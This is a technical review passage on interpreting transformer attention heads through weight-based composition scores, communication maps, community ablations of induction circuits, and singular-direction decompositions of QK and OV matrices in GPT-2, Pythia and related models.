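Yamagiwa and colleagues tested both measures on GPT-2 small, where they labelled 36 heads that belong to known groups, such as name movers and induction heads. They ranked all pairs of heads by each measure and checked how strongly labelled heads were concentrated in the top pairs. The area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the three routes, was 0.395 for the projection kernel and 0.265 for the composition score. A random ranking should get about 0.25, the share of heads with a label, so the composition score did little better than chance.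 The projection kernel also did better in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190).

This test only checks whether both heads in a pair are labelled, so a pair can count as a success even if neither head affects the other. Some of the top pairs match connections that path patching found, such as the one from S-inhibition head 8.10 to the queries of name mover 9.6. Other connections in the indirect object circuit don't appear even among the top 30 pairs for each route. For values, two general-purpose measures of matrix similarity did better than the projection kernel in GPT-2 small.

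The composition score also depends on how the weights are stored. Folding LayerNorm into the weights and centring the writes doesn't change the model's output, but it does change which pairs score highest. In GPT-2 small, only 16 of the 60 highest-scoring pairs (20 for each route) stayed in the top 60 after this step, including just one of the 20 query pairs. When pairs were ranked by the projection kernel instead, 57 of the top 60 stayed.

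A head reads the stream after LayerNorm has rescaled each coordinate, so the folded weights are the right ones to score. Wang uses them, but Yamagiwa and colleagues' main comparison uses the original weights, which may put the composition score at a disadvantage. TransformerLens folded the weights by default until 2026, when a new loading method replaced the old one. The same analysis can therefore give different scores in old and new versions of the library.

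Head 4.7 stood out under the projection kernel because it overlaps strongly with many earlier and later heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues then found that it attends almost entirely to its own token. They suggest that it relays information to later layers, but the residual stream carries information forward anyway, so it isn't clear what the head adds.

### A map of seven models

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang scored every possible connection in seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. Besides heads, the map includes MLP neurons, the embeddings and the unembedding. GPT-2 small has about 630 million such connections, and Pythia-6.9B has about 130 billion.

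Multiplying two full-size matrices for every pair of heads would be too slow. But a head's matrices pass through a bottleneck of 64 numbers in GPT-2 small, so the norm needs only 64 × 64 matrices. For K-composition,

$$\lVert W^2_{QK}W^1_{OV}\rVert_F^2 = \text{tr}\big(X^\top\, W^2_Q W_Q^{2\top}\, X\; W^1_V W_V^{1\top}\big), \qquad X = W^2_K W^1_O,$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is exact. The whole map takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B on one consumer graphics card.

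The table gives the percentage of head pairs at least two standard deviations above chance, followed by the percentage at least two below.

| Model | Queries | Keys | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 61 / 27 | 55 / 34 | 25 / 65 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 62 / 20 | 54 / 28 | 25 / 58 |
| GPT-2 Large | 70 / 15 | 63 / 23 | 32 / 51 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 48 / 33 | 40 / 39 | 24 / 57 |
| Pythia-160M | 65 / 16 | 50 / 27 | 21 / 63 |
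| Pythia-2.8B | 52 / 12 | 55 / 14 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50 / 10 | 84 / 4 | 31 / 50 |

In randomly initialised models, only 2% to 3% of pairs fall on each side, so training produces nearly all of this structure. In every trained model, queries and keys overlap with earlier writes more often than expected by chance, and values less often. The result for values agrees with Elhage and colleagues' finding that V-composition was rare in small models.

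Wang leaves open the question of why most value pairs score below chance. Low scores may limit interference, though nobody has tested this here. A head carries forward everything its value matrix picks up from the tokens it attends to, including other heads' writes that are of no use to it. Below-chance pairs still have a nonzero $C^2$. Their median z-score in GPT-2 small is −10, which for a pair with the same strengths as heads 4.7 and 8.10 would mean a $C^2$ about 28% below chance.

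Overlaps above chance appear earlier in training than overlaps below chance. After 1,000 of Pythia-160M's 143,000 training steps, 61% of key pairs and 73% of query pairs were already above chance, and almost none were below. The share of value pairs below chance was 7% at that point, and rose to 45% by step 4,000 and 63% by the end. The order was the same in Pythia-2.8B, where the share of value pairs below chance rose from 0% at step 1,000 to 9% at step 4,000 and 50% at the end.

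In the map for GPT-2 small, heads in layers 2 to 6 tend to overlap with heads one to three layers later, while heads in layers 7 to 11 mostly overlap with one another less than expected by chance. These averages can hide important exceptions. The indirect object circuit, for example, runs from S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 to name movers in layers 9 and 10.

Neurons show the clearest departure from chance. Among 623 million pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small, 140,927 have an absolute cosine of at least 0.2, while random directions should give about 14. The cosine is at least 0.5 in 2,066 pairs. On ordinary text, the activity of the two neurons in such a pair has a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

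### From scores to connections

Nearly half of all head pairs in GPT-2 small are significantly above chance, too many to treat each as a connection. Wang therefore compares each pair with other trained pairs that use the same route and are the same number of layers apart:

$$z_e = \frac{C_e - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

MAD is the median distance of the group's scores from their median, and the factor 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation when the scores are normally distributed. The strongest pairs inflate the ordinary standard deviation by up to a factor of five, so using the mean and standard deviation instead would remove 61% of the connections found.

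A standard correction for testing many pairs then sets the threshold, aiming for at most 5% false discoveries. In GPT-2 small, it selects 1,051 of the 28,512 candidates, each a pair of heads and a route. A false discovery here is a candidate whose score stands out by chance from a bell curve fitted to the bulk of the scores, so the model doesn't necessarily use the other 95% of the selected candidates.

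Distant heads are linked more often than close ones. At least one route qualifies in 6.4% of head pairs in adjacent layers and 13.9% of pairs ten layers apart. Wang uses a separate baseline for each distance, so the higher rate means that more pairs stand out from their baseline at long range, not that distant heads overlap more strongly.

Wang then applied the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups of heads with more links among themselves than their total number of links would predict. It divided 133 of the 144 heads into five communities of 19 to 38 heads, each spread over at least eight layers. The division is fairly stable, since nine of ten runs gave five communities, but many links still run between communities.

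One community of 30 heads contains the five heads that behave most clearly as induction heads, along with name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Previous-token head 4.11 has the highest K-composition score into each of the five. The induction circuit requires this connection, and the scores were calculated without any text.

### Removing one community

To test whether the community does the work of induction, Wang gave GPT-2 small a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of the block. The induction gain is the loss on the first block minus the loss on the second. Nothing but copying can make the second block easier to predict. The intact model's loss fell from 12.61 to 0.21 nats, a gain of 12.40. (Each additional nat of loss means that the probability of the right token falls by a factor of about 2.7.)

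Wang replaced the output of chosen heads with its average and measured how much of the gain disappeared. The controls were random sets with as many heads in each layer as the chosen set.

| Heads removed | Number | Gain lost | Median control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The other community heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
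| All but the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

Removing the whole community raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, so it did some damage beyond induction. But the controls show that removing 30 heads doesn't normally stop the model from copying.

The 24 other heads look unimportant on their own, since removing one of their control sets eliminated 36.1% of the gain. Head 4.11 also seems to matter little by itself. But removing it together with the 24 eliminates 72.9% of the gain, far more than the sum of the two separate effects. This would be expected if some of the 24 can do the job of head 4.11 when it is missing. Testing heads one at a time would not have revealed this interaction.

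The evidence from other models is mixed. In GPT-2 Medium, removing a community of 47 heads eliminated 93.4% of the gain, compared with 2.0% for the controls. In GPT-Neo-125M, removing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer eliminated 97.1%, so the result there gives no evidence about the community. In Pythia-2.8B, removing the community eliminated 97.1%, while removing the same number of heads from outside it eliminated only 2.9%. Community membership is therefore informative in Pythia-2.8B, but it hardly narrows the search, because the community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads (43%).

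Wang chose this community because it contained the known induction heads, and didn't test what the other four do. The scores also helped find neurons that support induction. In GPT-2 small, removing the 1,000 neurons with the strongest overlap into the five induction heads reduced the gain by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. Removing only the top 100 reduced it by less than 1%.

### Deleting two dimensions

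Wang also used the scores to look for directions of the residual stream that induction depends on throughout the model. The first step adds up how strongly every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream uses a given direction, leaving out the MLPs:

$$S = \sum_X \frac{XX^\top}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}.$$

Here $X$ ranges over the four matrices of every head, each arranged with one row per stream dimension, and the embedding and unembedding matrices. For a unit direction $v$, the number $v^\top S v$ is the sum of $v$'s squared composition scores with all these matrices. The eigenvectors of $S$ with the largest eigenvalues are the most heavily shared directions. Wang chose the two of the top ten that carry the most positional information relative to token-identity information, because induction depends on position.

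GPT-2's positional embedding matrix shows which directions carry position. The Pythia models have no such matrix, so Wang estimated one from their activations on random tokens. For those models, the method therefore uses activations as well as weights.

Wang removed the two chosen dimensions from the stream before every layer and before the unembedding. For comparison, Wang also removed the two directions along which activations vary most (activation PCA), the two coordinates with the largest activations (outlier dimensions), the two main directions of the positional matrix (positional PCA), and random pairs of directions. Each cell gives the share of the induction gain lost, then the rise (in nats) in loss on ordinary text.

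| Dimensions removed | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Pythia-160M | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's method | 92.3% / 1.6 | 82.5% / 3.4 | 81.8% / 1.3 | 95.8% / 8.1 | 85.9% / 9.7 | 89.5% / 8.6 |
| Activation PCA | 87.4% / 7.0 | 88.5% / 7.7 | 86.6% / 3.4 | 42.0% / 3.8 | 78.0% / 7.2 | 84.5% / 8.2 |
| Outlier dimensions | 57.5% / 4.2 | 71.2% / 5.1 | −19.0% / 1.8 | 35.4% / 2.4 | 83.5% / 6.9 | 36.5% / 8.4 |
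| Positional PCA | 31.3% / 0.4 | 2.3% / 0.1 | 2.0% / 0.0 | 32.1% / 4.2 | 87.9% / 6.5 | 68.1% / 9.3 |
| Random | 0.2% / 0.1 | 1.3% / 0.1 | 0.1% / 0.0 | 3.0% / 0.2 | 0.2% / 0.0 | 0.2% / 0.0 |

GPT-Neo-125M is missing because deleting two random dimensions already destroyed 60% to 98% of its gain.

Wang's method is the only one that removes more than 80% of the gain in all six models. In GPT-2 small the effect is also fairly specific to copying. The loss on the repeated block rose from 0.25 to 11.89 nats, so the model had nearly stopped copying. The loss on the first random block rose only from 12.56 to 12.84, so the model otherwise still worked, though clearly worse than before.

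The Pythia results don't support the same conclusion. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, so a rise of 8 to 10 nats on ordinary text leaves a model about as bad as guessing. A model this badly damaged can't copy either, whether or not the deleted directions have a special role in induction. In Pythia-2.8B, positional PCA removed slightly more of the gain and raised the loss on ordinary text less. "Induction-critical", Wang's name for the deleted subspace, therefore fits the GPT-2 models much better than the Pythia models.

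### Possible channels and actual use

The raw composition score proved too noisy in earlier work to pick out the connections that matter in trained language models. The newer baselines partly fix this, but neither makes a narrow channel stand out. The exact chance level makes scores comparable between models, and the comparison with similar pairs removes overlap common to most heads.

Suppose two heads in GPT-2 small each have 64 equally strong directions and share exactly one of them, with the rest oriented at random. On average, the shared direction raises $C$ from 0.036 to only about 0.039, a z-score of about 8. The median z-score of above-chance key pairs in GPT-2 small is 16, so this pair would not stand out even though it has a perfect one-dimensional channel. Scoring one singular direction at a time keeps the other directions from diluting the shared one.

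The score also weights every input direction equally, although the vectors in a real residual stream are concentrated in some directions. Two heads can share a strong direction that the writer almost never uses. Even when the writer does use it, the reader's attention stays the same if every source's attention score rises by the same amount. Wang therefore describes the map as showing potential connections. Finding which ones carry information on a given prompt requires the model's activations.

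The weights can also understate a connection. Wang leaves out the term in which a writer contributes to both the reader's query and key, after proving that its normalised score can't exceed the Q- or K-composition score. But that bound on the weights doesn't limit how much the term contributes on actual text. In Catruna and Radoi's diffusion models, this term was the largest part of the induction heads' attention scores.

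In Pythia, the QK matrix changes with the distance between two tokens. Wang's formula leaves out the rotation that causes this, so its query and key scores strictly describe only a token attending to itself. The projection kernel avoids this problem because rotating a query or key doesn't change which stream directions the head can read. But Yamagiwa and colleagues note that many recent models share key and value matrices between heads, which produces ties when they rank heads by their incoming connections. They tested no model with more than a billion parameters.

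## Splitting heads into single directions to find narrow channels

The composition score can hide a channel that uses only one of a head's many directions, so researchers have also scored singular directions one at a time.

### How a whole-matrix score hides a channel

A writer and a reader in GPT-2 small could each have 64 equally strong directions and share exactly one, with all the others perpendicular to one another. Of the 4,096 ways to pair a writer direction with a reader direction, one would have a squared cosine of 1 and the rest would have 0, so $C^2 = 1/4096$. This is below the chance level of 1/768, so these two heads would score lower than two randomly oriented heads, despite having a perfect channel between them.

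If we keep only the writer's shared direction, $C^2$ rises to 1/64, 12 times the chance level. Each of the other 63 directions scores 0 on its own.

In general, let $C_\ell$ be the score between the writer's $\ell$-th direction alone and the whole reader. With $p_k$ and $q_\ell$ again standing for the shares of squared strength in the reader and the writer,

$$C^2 = \sum_\ell q_\ell\, C_\ell^2, \qquad C_\ell^2 = \sum_k p_k \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}.$$

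The whole-matrix score weights each of the writer's directions by its squared strength, so a channel in a weak direction is especially easy to miss.

### The inhibition and duplicate-token channels

Merullo and colleagues scored single directions in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit because scores for whole matrices were too noisy to identify the circuit's connections. They split the writing head's OV matrix into its 64 rank-one terms and scored each term against the reading head. Each term is labeled with its head's number followed by its rank in strength, counting from zero, so 8.6.2 is the third-strongest term of head 8.6.

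| Route | Writer | Reader | Terms that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | name mover 9.9 | mostly one per head, such as 8.6.2 |
| Values | duplicate-token head 3.0 | S-inhibition head 7.9 | two, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 |
| Keys | previous-token head 4.11 | induction head 5.5 | none |

Term 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the average term of its head. Merullo and colleagues also tested the two directions for the duplicate-token head on long sequences of random tokens with some repeats inserted. The directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

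The negative result for keys may reflect how much information the heads have to pass on. An S-inhibition head only has to pass on which of two names to avoid, and one number is enough for that. A previous-token head has to pass on which of about 50,000 tokens came before, which probably takes many directions. No single term would then stand out, so scoring directions one at a time could miss this wide channel, though the whole-matrix score could still be high. Wang's map fits this explanation, because head 4.11 has the highest K-composition score into each of the five clearest induction heads.

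To test whether the model uses these directions, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value to zero, rebuilt the head's matrices and ran the model on the indirect object task. They measured the inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention weight on "Mary" minus its weight on the first "John". Removing the highest-scoring term from a single S-inhibition head generally lowered this score by 7% to 14%, though removing it from head 7.3 had little effect. These drops are modest, but each edit left the other S-inhibition heads intact.

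A stricter test kept only one term in each S-inhibition head. Keeping the terms that scored highest against head 9.9 lowered the inhibition score from 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping those with the largest singular values lowered it to 0.04. A head's largest term is therefore not necessarily the one used by a particular head that reads its output. The drop to 0.3 also shows that the one-dimensional channels don't carry the whole signal.

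In Pythia-160M, the one S-inhibition head found by path patching, 6.6, similarly influences name mover 9.5 mainly through a single term, 6.6.2. Merullo and colleagues strengthened inhibition in copies of the model saved earlier in training by adding this term, and weakened it by subtracting the term.

### Choosing which name the model avoids

A rank-one term always writes along the same line, so its signal on a given prompt is one number. Merullo and colleagues took 200 prompts, half with "Mary" first and half with "John" first, and replaced the entire output of head 8.10 with multiples of the output direction of 8.10.1. Scaling the direction one way made the name mover avoid the first name, and scaling it the other way made the name mover avoid the second, regardless of which name was repeated. Random heads and terms outside the channel did not have this effect.

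The replacement vector came from the weights and contained no information about the prompt, so the signal means something like "avoid the first name" rather than "avoid John". Wang and colleagues had already found that the S-inhibition heads mostly pass on position, and this experiment isolates that information in a single direction. Adding vectors from the plane of 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 to the residual stream at either name, just before the S-inhibition heads, also changed which name the name mover avoided.

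Those experiments measured attention. To test the effect on the model's answer, Merullo and colleagues swapped the content of the inhibition channels between pairs of nearly identical prompts. The swap removed 97.5% of the logit difference, but the model switched to the other prompt's answer in only 35% of cases. In earlier work, a direction found by optimising for this task scored 111.5% and 45.1% on the same two measures. The singular directions come close to those results without any optimisation.

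The method also suggested new connections. Heads 6.1, 6.2, 6.7 and 8.3, which nobody had linked to name mover 9.9, each have a term with a high score into 9.9's queries. Term 8.3.0 has the highest score of all, yet removing it lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems instead to attend to nouns that suit the current verb. In sentences such as "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gave about 35% of its attention to the noun, compared with about 5% when the verb did not suit the noun. Using 8.3.0 to steer head 9.9 towards the same words raised 9.9's attention to them only from 9% to 12% on average, and not consistently.

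### Recalling an item from a list

Merullo and colleagues found that on ordinary web text, the S-inhibition heads are active mainly in lists, where they attend from a comma to earlier items. This suggested that the heads more generally help the model avoid repeating itself. To test this, they built a task in which the first sentence lists objects to buy, the second mentions all but one of them in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. They made 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

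GPT-2 small does worse as the list grows, and it tends to name the last object even when that is wrong. With three or more objects, scaling one inhibition direction could move the name mover's attention only to the first or last object. The researchers therefore used three directions at once, from heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. They tested all 9,261 combinations of 21 values per direction and recorded which object the name mover attended to most.

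The space divided into wedges, one for each position in the list. Each new object added a wedge, and at around nine or ten objects the wedges became small and began to break up. Merullo and colleagues concluded that long lists are hard partly because too many positions have to share this small space.

Setting the three directions to a point in the region for the correct object raised accuracy on lists of three from 64% to 86%. On lists of eight, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves on lists of four.

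This intervention uses the position of the right answer, which the model normally has to compute. The gains show that the channel can direct the name mover to a chosen item, but they don't show that the model could solve the task if the channel were wider. Accuracy on lists of eight was still only about 51% with the correct position supplied, which is better evidence for crowding. This evidence is still indirect, because other heads also affect the answer and the researchers may not have searched the best range of values.

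Larger models also have trouble with long lists. Among models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, accuracy fell more slowly in the larger ones as lists grew, and Pythia-6.9B did well up to about ten objects. Merullo and colleagues did not test whether these models use the same mechanism.

### Why a singular direction might match a feature

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) examines when the directions of a head's QK matrix should match features.

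They started with a toy model whose features are known. Each token is a sum of features, with 20 features represented in 10 dimensions. The model learns the feature directions and one attention head at the same time. One part of the loss trains the model to recover each feature's strength from the sum, and the rest trains the head to attend to a source token when one chosen feature is in the destination token and another is in the source.

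After training, the QK matrix had one large singular value. The destination-side direction for that value matched the first chosen feature, and the source-side direction matched the second. In a larger model, with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 chosen pairs, all the chosen features matched singular directions. The more a pair was supposed to add to the attention score, the larger its singular value. In a model with four pairs, the most important pair lined up with a singular direction first, and the others followed one by one.

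To explain this, Franco and colleagues proved what the QK matrix should be if the features stay fixed and only one pair matters. Let $x_1$ and $y_1$ be the destination and source features in that pair. Then

$$W_{QK} \propto \big(\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1\big)\big(\Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1\big)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_X=\sum_i x_i x_i^\top, \quad \Sigma_Y=\sum_i y_i y_i^\top.$$

This matrix has rank one, so its only singular directions are $\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1$ and $\Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1$. The inverse matrices tilt the directions away from other features that could trigger the head by mistake. For example, suppose the destination features are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and the head has to detect the first. Then

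$$\Sigma_X=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_X^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75\\-0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular direction is tilted about 18 degrees from the feature, away from $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. Adding a fourth feature, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, makes $\Sigma_X$ twice the identity matrix. The features are then isotropic (they cover all directions equally), and the singular direction matches the first feature exactly.

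The proof assumes that the head learns to imitate attention produced by a matrix of this form. It shows that no other QK matrix would give the same attention, even though softmax discards some information about the scores. But it doesn't show that training a language model gives any head such a simple target.

A second theorem allows features that are only nearly isotropic. It writes $\Sigma_X = \frac{N}{D}(I+E_X)$ for $N$ features in $D$ dimensions, does the same for $\Sigma_Y$, and limits the angle between each singular direction and its feature:

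$$\sin(\text{angle}) < \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}, \qquad \tau = 4\lVert E_X\rVert\,\lVert E_Y\rVert + 2\lVert E_X\rVert + 2\lVert E_Y\rVert < 1.$$

Here $\lVert E\rVert$ is the largest singular value of $E$. Since a sine never exceeds 1, the bound is informative only when $\tau$ is below one half. If the two deviations are equal, each must be below about 0.11 for this to hold. Franco and colleagues estimated the deviation in GPT-2 small from 24,576 learned features per layer and got values between 10 and 55, so the theorem provides no guarantee for that model.

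They also tested larger deviations directly, by stretching the toy model's features along a random direction and training only the head. The average cosine between a chosen feature and its best-matching singular direction stayed above 0.75, even near the upper end of GPT-2's range. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in ten dimensions a random vector already has a cosine of about 0.6 with the nearest of ten perpendicular axes. The test also stretched the features along only one direction, whereas real features may deviate from isotropy along many at once.

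### Features that are not perpendicular

Singular directions are always perpendicular, even when the features a head responds to are not. Suppose a head responds to two equally important pairs of features, so that $W_{QK}=x_1y_1^\top+x_2y_2^\top$, with $y_1$ and $y_2$ perpendicular but $x_1$ and $x_2$ only 60 degrees apart. The destination-side singular directions are then $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, rescaled to length 1. Each of the features $x_1$ and $x_2$ has a cosine of 0.87 with the first direction and 0.5 (ignoring the sign) with the second. Both directions, including the stronger one, therefore mix the two features instead of representing either one alone.

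In the toy model, training largely avoids this by making the features that matter to the head perpendicular to the others, because overlapping features are harder to recover from the sum. Franco and colleagues proved that a penalty on overlap has this effect if the features can become perpendicular without making attention worse. A head in GPT-2 small also needs only its own features to be perpendicular, and the stream has 768 dimensions, of which the head can use only 64. However, that stream serves 144 heads that may need different features, while the toy model has only one head.

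A head can also have more feature pairs than directions. When the researchers gave a five-dimensional head up to ten feature pairs, the most important pairs still got a singular direction each, and the rest shared the weakest one. The head couldn't distinguish the features that shared a direction, so it could respond to a destination feature from one pair together with a source feature from another.

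### When strengths are nearly equal

If two terms have exactly the same strength, the decomposition is not unique, because any two perpendicular axes in the plane they span are equally valid. This affects the example at the start of this section, where all 64 strengths are equal. The decomposition could return 64 axes that each have a squared cosine of 1/64 with the shared direction. Every axis would then score $C_\ell^2=1/4096$, and the channel would be as hard to see as before.

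Exact ties in strength are unlikely in a trained head, but near-ties make the singular directions unstable. Suppose a two-by-two matrix has strengths 1.01 and 0.99 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Changing both zeros to 0.01 turns its singular directions by 22.5 degrees. The same change to a matrix with strengths 3 and 1 turns them by only 0.3 degrees.

The toy experiments don't test this problem because Franco and colleagues gave each feature pair a different target strength whenever they included several. The projection kernel of Yamagiwa and colleagues avoids ties because it depends only on the whole subspace that a head uses, but this also means it can't isolate one direction within that subspace.

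Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that near-ties did not distort the inhibition channels. The channels' scores stood out in one or two terms, but would have spread over many if the decomposition had cut across the channels arbitrarily.

### What happens in trained models

Because no one has a list of GPT-2's true features to compare with its singular directions, Franco and colleagues tested the match indirectly. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, and those features line up with singular directions, then a few terms should account for most of the attention score. They measured each score relative to the average score of the other sources, since only differences between scores affect attention.

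For 12 heads in Pythia-160M's indirect object circuit, measured on a single prompt, the scores came to depend on fewer terms as the model trained. By the end of training, one to four terms were typically enough to reach the full relative score, though some heads showed the effect much less clearly. In the trained GPT-2 small, tested on 128 prompts, most heads in the circuit also needed only a few terms.

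Two results suggest that a few large singular values do not simply dominate every score. The terms that contributed most often had some of the smallest singular values. Also, randomly rotating the singular directions while keeping the singular values eliminated the trend towards fewer terms.

The count of terms can be misleadingly low because contributions can be negative. If four terms contribute 5, 4, −3 and −4, the total is 2. The first term alone exceeds that total, so the count is one, although all four terms matter. Even when the count is small, each direction doesn't necessarily represent one feature. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular directions may match a direction that many features share.

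### Several functions in one head

If singular directions do separate features, a single head could do several jobs. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for such jobs in GPT-2 small by learning which directions each task needs. They gave every singular direction of the heads and MLPs a mask $m_i$ between 0 and 1, so that a matrix becomes

$$\widetilde W=\sum_i m_i\,\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top.$$

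Training adjusted only the masks, not the model's weights, to keep the model's predictions close to the original while making the masks as small as possible. Activations from a corrupted prompt replaced whatever a mask removed in the OV matrices and MLPs, but parts of the QK matrices were removed without replacement.

Besides the indirect object task, Ahmad and colleagues used the year-completion task on which Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC, and tag questions such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't". In the table, a direction counts as removed if its mask fell below 0.01.

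| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence from full model | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

Exact match on the year task is low partly because the task has many correct answers. The masked models are still approximations, though, and they are noticeably less accurate on the indirect object task. The masks did much better than keeping the strongest directions or a random selection. This supports the masks' choice of which singular directions to keep, but it isn't evidence that singular directions are better than some other set of axes.

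Ahmad and colleagues then examined the QK matrix of name mover 9.6, numbering its directions from one. Direction 1 picks out the first token of the text. Direction 7 separates names from actions, adding an average of +3.5 to the attention score for words like "Kevin" and −4.4 for words like "gave". Direction 28 responds strongly to names, usually more on first mention than on later ones. Their masks were 0.53, 0.64 and 0.97 respectively, so the weakest of the three mattered most for the task.

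Other name movers showed similar divisions. In head 9.9, direction 16 gave the second mention of a name an attention score 2.31 lower on average than the first mention. Some of the proposed functions have little support. Direction 20 of head 10.0 favoured the indirect object, as proposed, in only 54% to 59% of cases, and choosing between two names at random would give 50%.

In the gender task, several OV directions raise the logits of "he" and related words, or of "she" and related words. To test their causal effect, the researchers set each direction's activation on a prompt to its average for the opposite gender. This flipped 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the strength of the change raised these figures to 100% and 67%, and multiplying it by five brought both to 100%. Near-perfect control therefore depends on pushing the directions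 well beyond their usual range, at least for "she" prompts.

The words a direction promotes are a poor guide to what it does. For example, one direction in head 11.7 has a very large singular value of 22 and promotes "her" and "she", but it is almost equally active on prompts about men and women (0.755 and 0.774), so it can't help the model choose a pronoun. The learned mask almost entirely removed it.

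Cho and colleagues describe a head as a set of gated channels. Besides matching a QK term, a source must line up with one of the OV matrix's input directions, or the head has little to write. If $v_j$ are those input directions and $\omega_j$ their strengths, a fully attended source with vector $x_s$ makes the head write a vector of length

$$\sqrt{\sum_j \omega_j^2\,(v_j\cdot x_s)^2}.$$

For example, with strengths of 3 and 1 and components of 1 and 2, the length is $\sqrt{9+4}\approx3.6$. The output directions determine this vector's direction but not its length.

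Cho and colleagues applied an automatic interpretation method to the three strongest directions of each of the 512 heads in Llama 3.2-1B. A language model reads 16 text samples that strongly activate a direction and writes a description of it. The description is then scored on how well it distinguishes 8 new activating samples from 20 others. The F1 score combines the share of activating samples found with the share of selected samples that are correct. Random guessing scores 0.143.

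For one head in layer 11, the descriptions of the second QK term are about holidays and score 0.96 on the destination side and 1.00 on the source side. In one text, the head attended from "pumpkin" to earlier Halloween-related words, and setting the term's singular value to zero weakened this attention. Another term of the same head concerns places, as in "from" followed by a location.

Many other directions scored zero, and even high scores aren't strong evidence, because the same method can produce plausible descriptions of random directions, as Cho and colleagues point out. The ablations are more informative, but the researchers show them only for selected examples. Their decomposition, like Wang's scores, leaves out rotary positions. Franco and colleagues found, in a small extension of their toy model, that singular directions can still match features when a head uses rotary positions.

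*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the same kind of decomposition to OV matrices in CLIP, a model that connects images with text, and treats the directions with the largest singular values as a head's most significant features. In language models, looking only at those directions can miss the ones that matter for a task. For example, the inhibition term of head 7.9 in GPT-2 small is only the head's seventh strongest, so searching only the top three would miss it.

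## Tracing the signals behind one attention decision

A head's singular directions, computed from its weights, cover everything it can respond to. Researchers also need the vectors from the model's run on a prompt to learn which of these directions made the head attend to a particular token, and which earlier components wrote along them. Gabriel Franco and Mark Crovella of Boston University have developed three successive methods for this, the last with two colleagues. All three use a single ordinary run of the model, while patching needs a second prompt.

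### Splitting a score by direction and by writer

The singular value decomposition splits a score into one term per direction, $\sigma_k(u_k\cdot x_d)(v_k\cdot x_s)$. The destination's vector is itself a sum of writes, so each term splits again:

$$\text{score}(d,s)=\sum_k\sum_c \sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot w_{c,d})\,(v_k\cdot x_s).$$

Here $w_{c,d}$ is what component $c$ wrote at the destination, with the LayerNorm scale frozen and biases absorbed as before. Splitting the source's vector the same way gives the matching sum for the keys. In GPT-2 small, 118 components write to the residual stream before head 9.9, counting the embeddings as one, and the head has 64 directions, so each sum has 118 × 64 = 7,552 terms.

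Suppose a much smaller head has two directions, and the terms on its destination side are as follows.

| Writer | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Everything else | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Sum | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The first two methods start by choosing directions, so they would drop direction 2, whose terms cancel, and miss the 3 that B contributes. The third method would find that contribution because it chooses among the six individual terms.

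### Sparse attention decomposition

The earliest method, which Franco and Crovella published in 2024, is based on the hypothesis that when a head attends to a token, only a few directions produce most of the score. To find them, the method sorts the score's terms from lowest to highest and discards them in that order for as long as the running total stays at or below zero. The discarded terms, which it treats as noise, are the largest set that sums to zero or less. It keeps the rest.

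For example, the terms 9, 7, 3, 1, −2 and −4 add up to a score of 14. The rule discards −4, −2, 1 and 3, which sum to −2, and keeps 9 and 7. The kept terms are always positive. In GPT-2 small, the rule usually kept 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often only two or three.

The number of directions that account for an attention score depends on what the head does. On one indirect object prompt, S-inhibition head 8.6 gave a pair of tokens a score of 28.1 and an attention weight of about 0.83. About six directions accounted for that score, and the same directions recurred across 256 prompts.

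| Head | Role | Directions that carry the score |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | previous-token | mainly one |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | about six |
| 9.9 | name mover | a larger but recurring set |
| 3.0 | duplicate-token | many |

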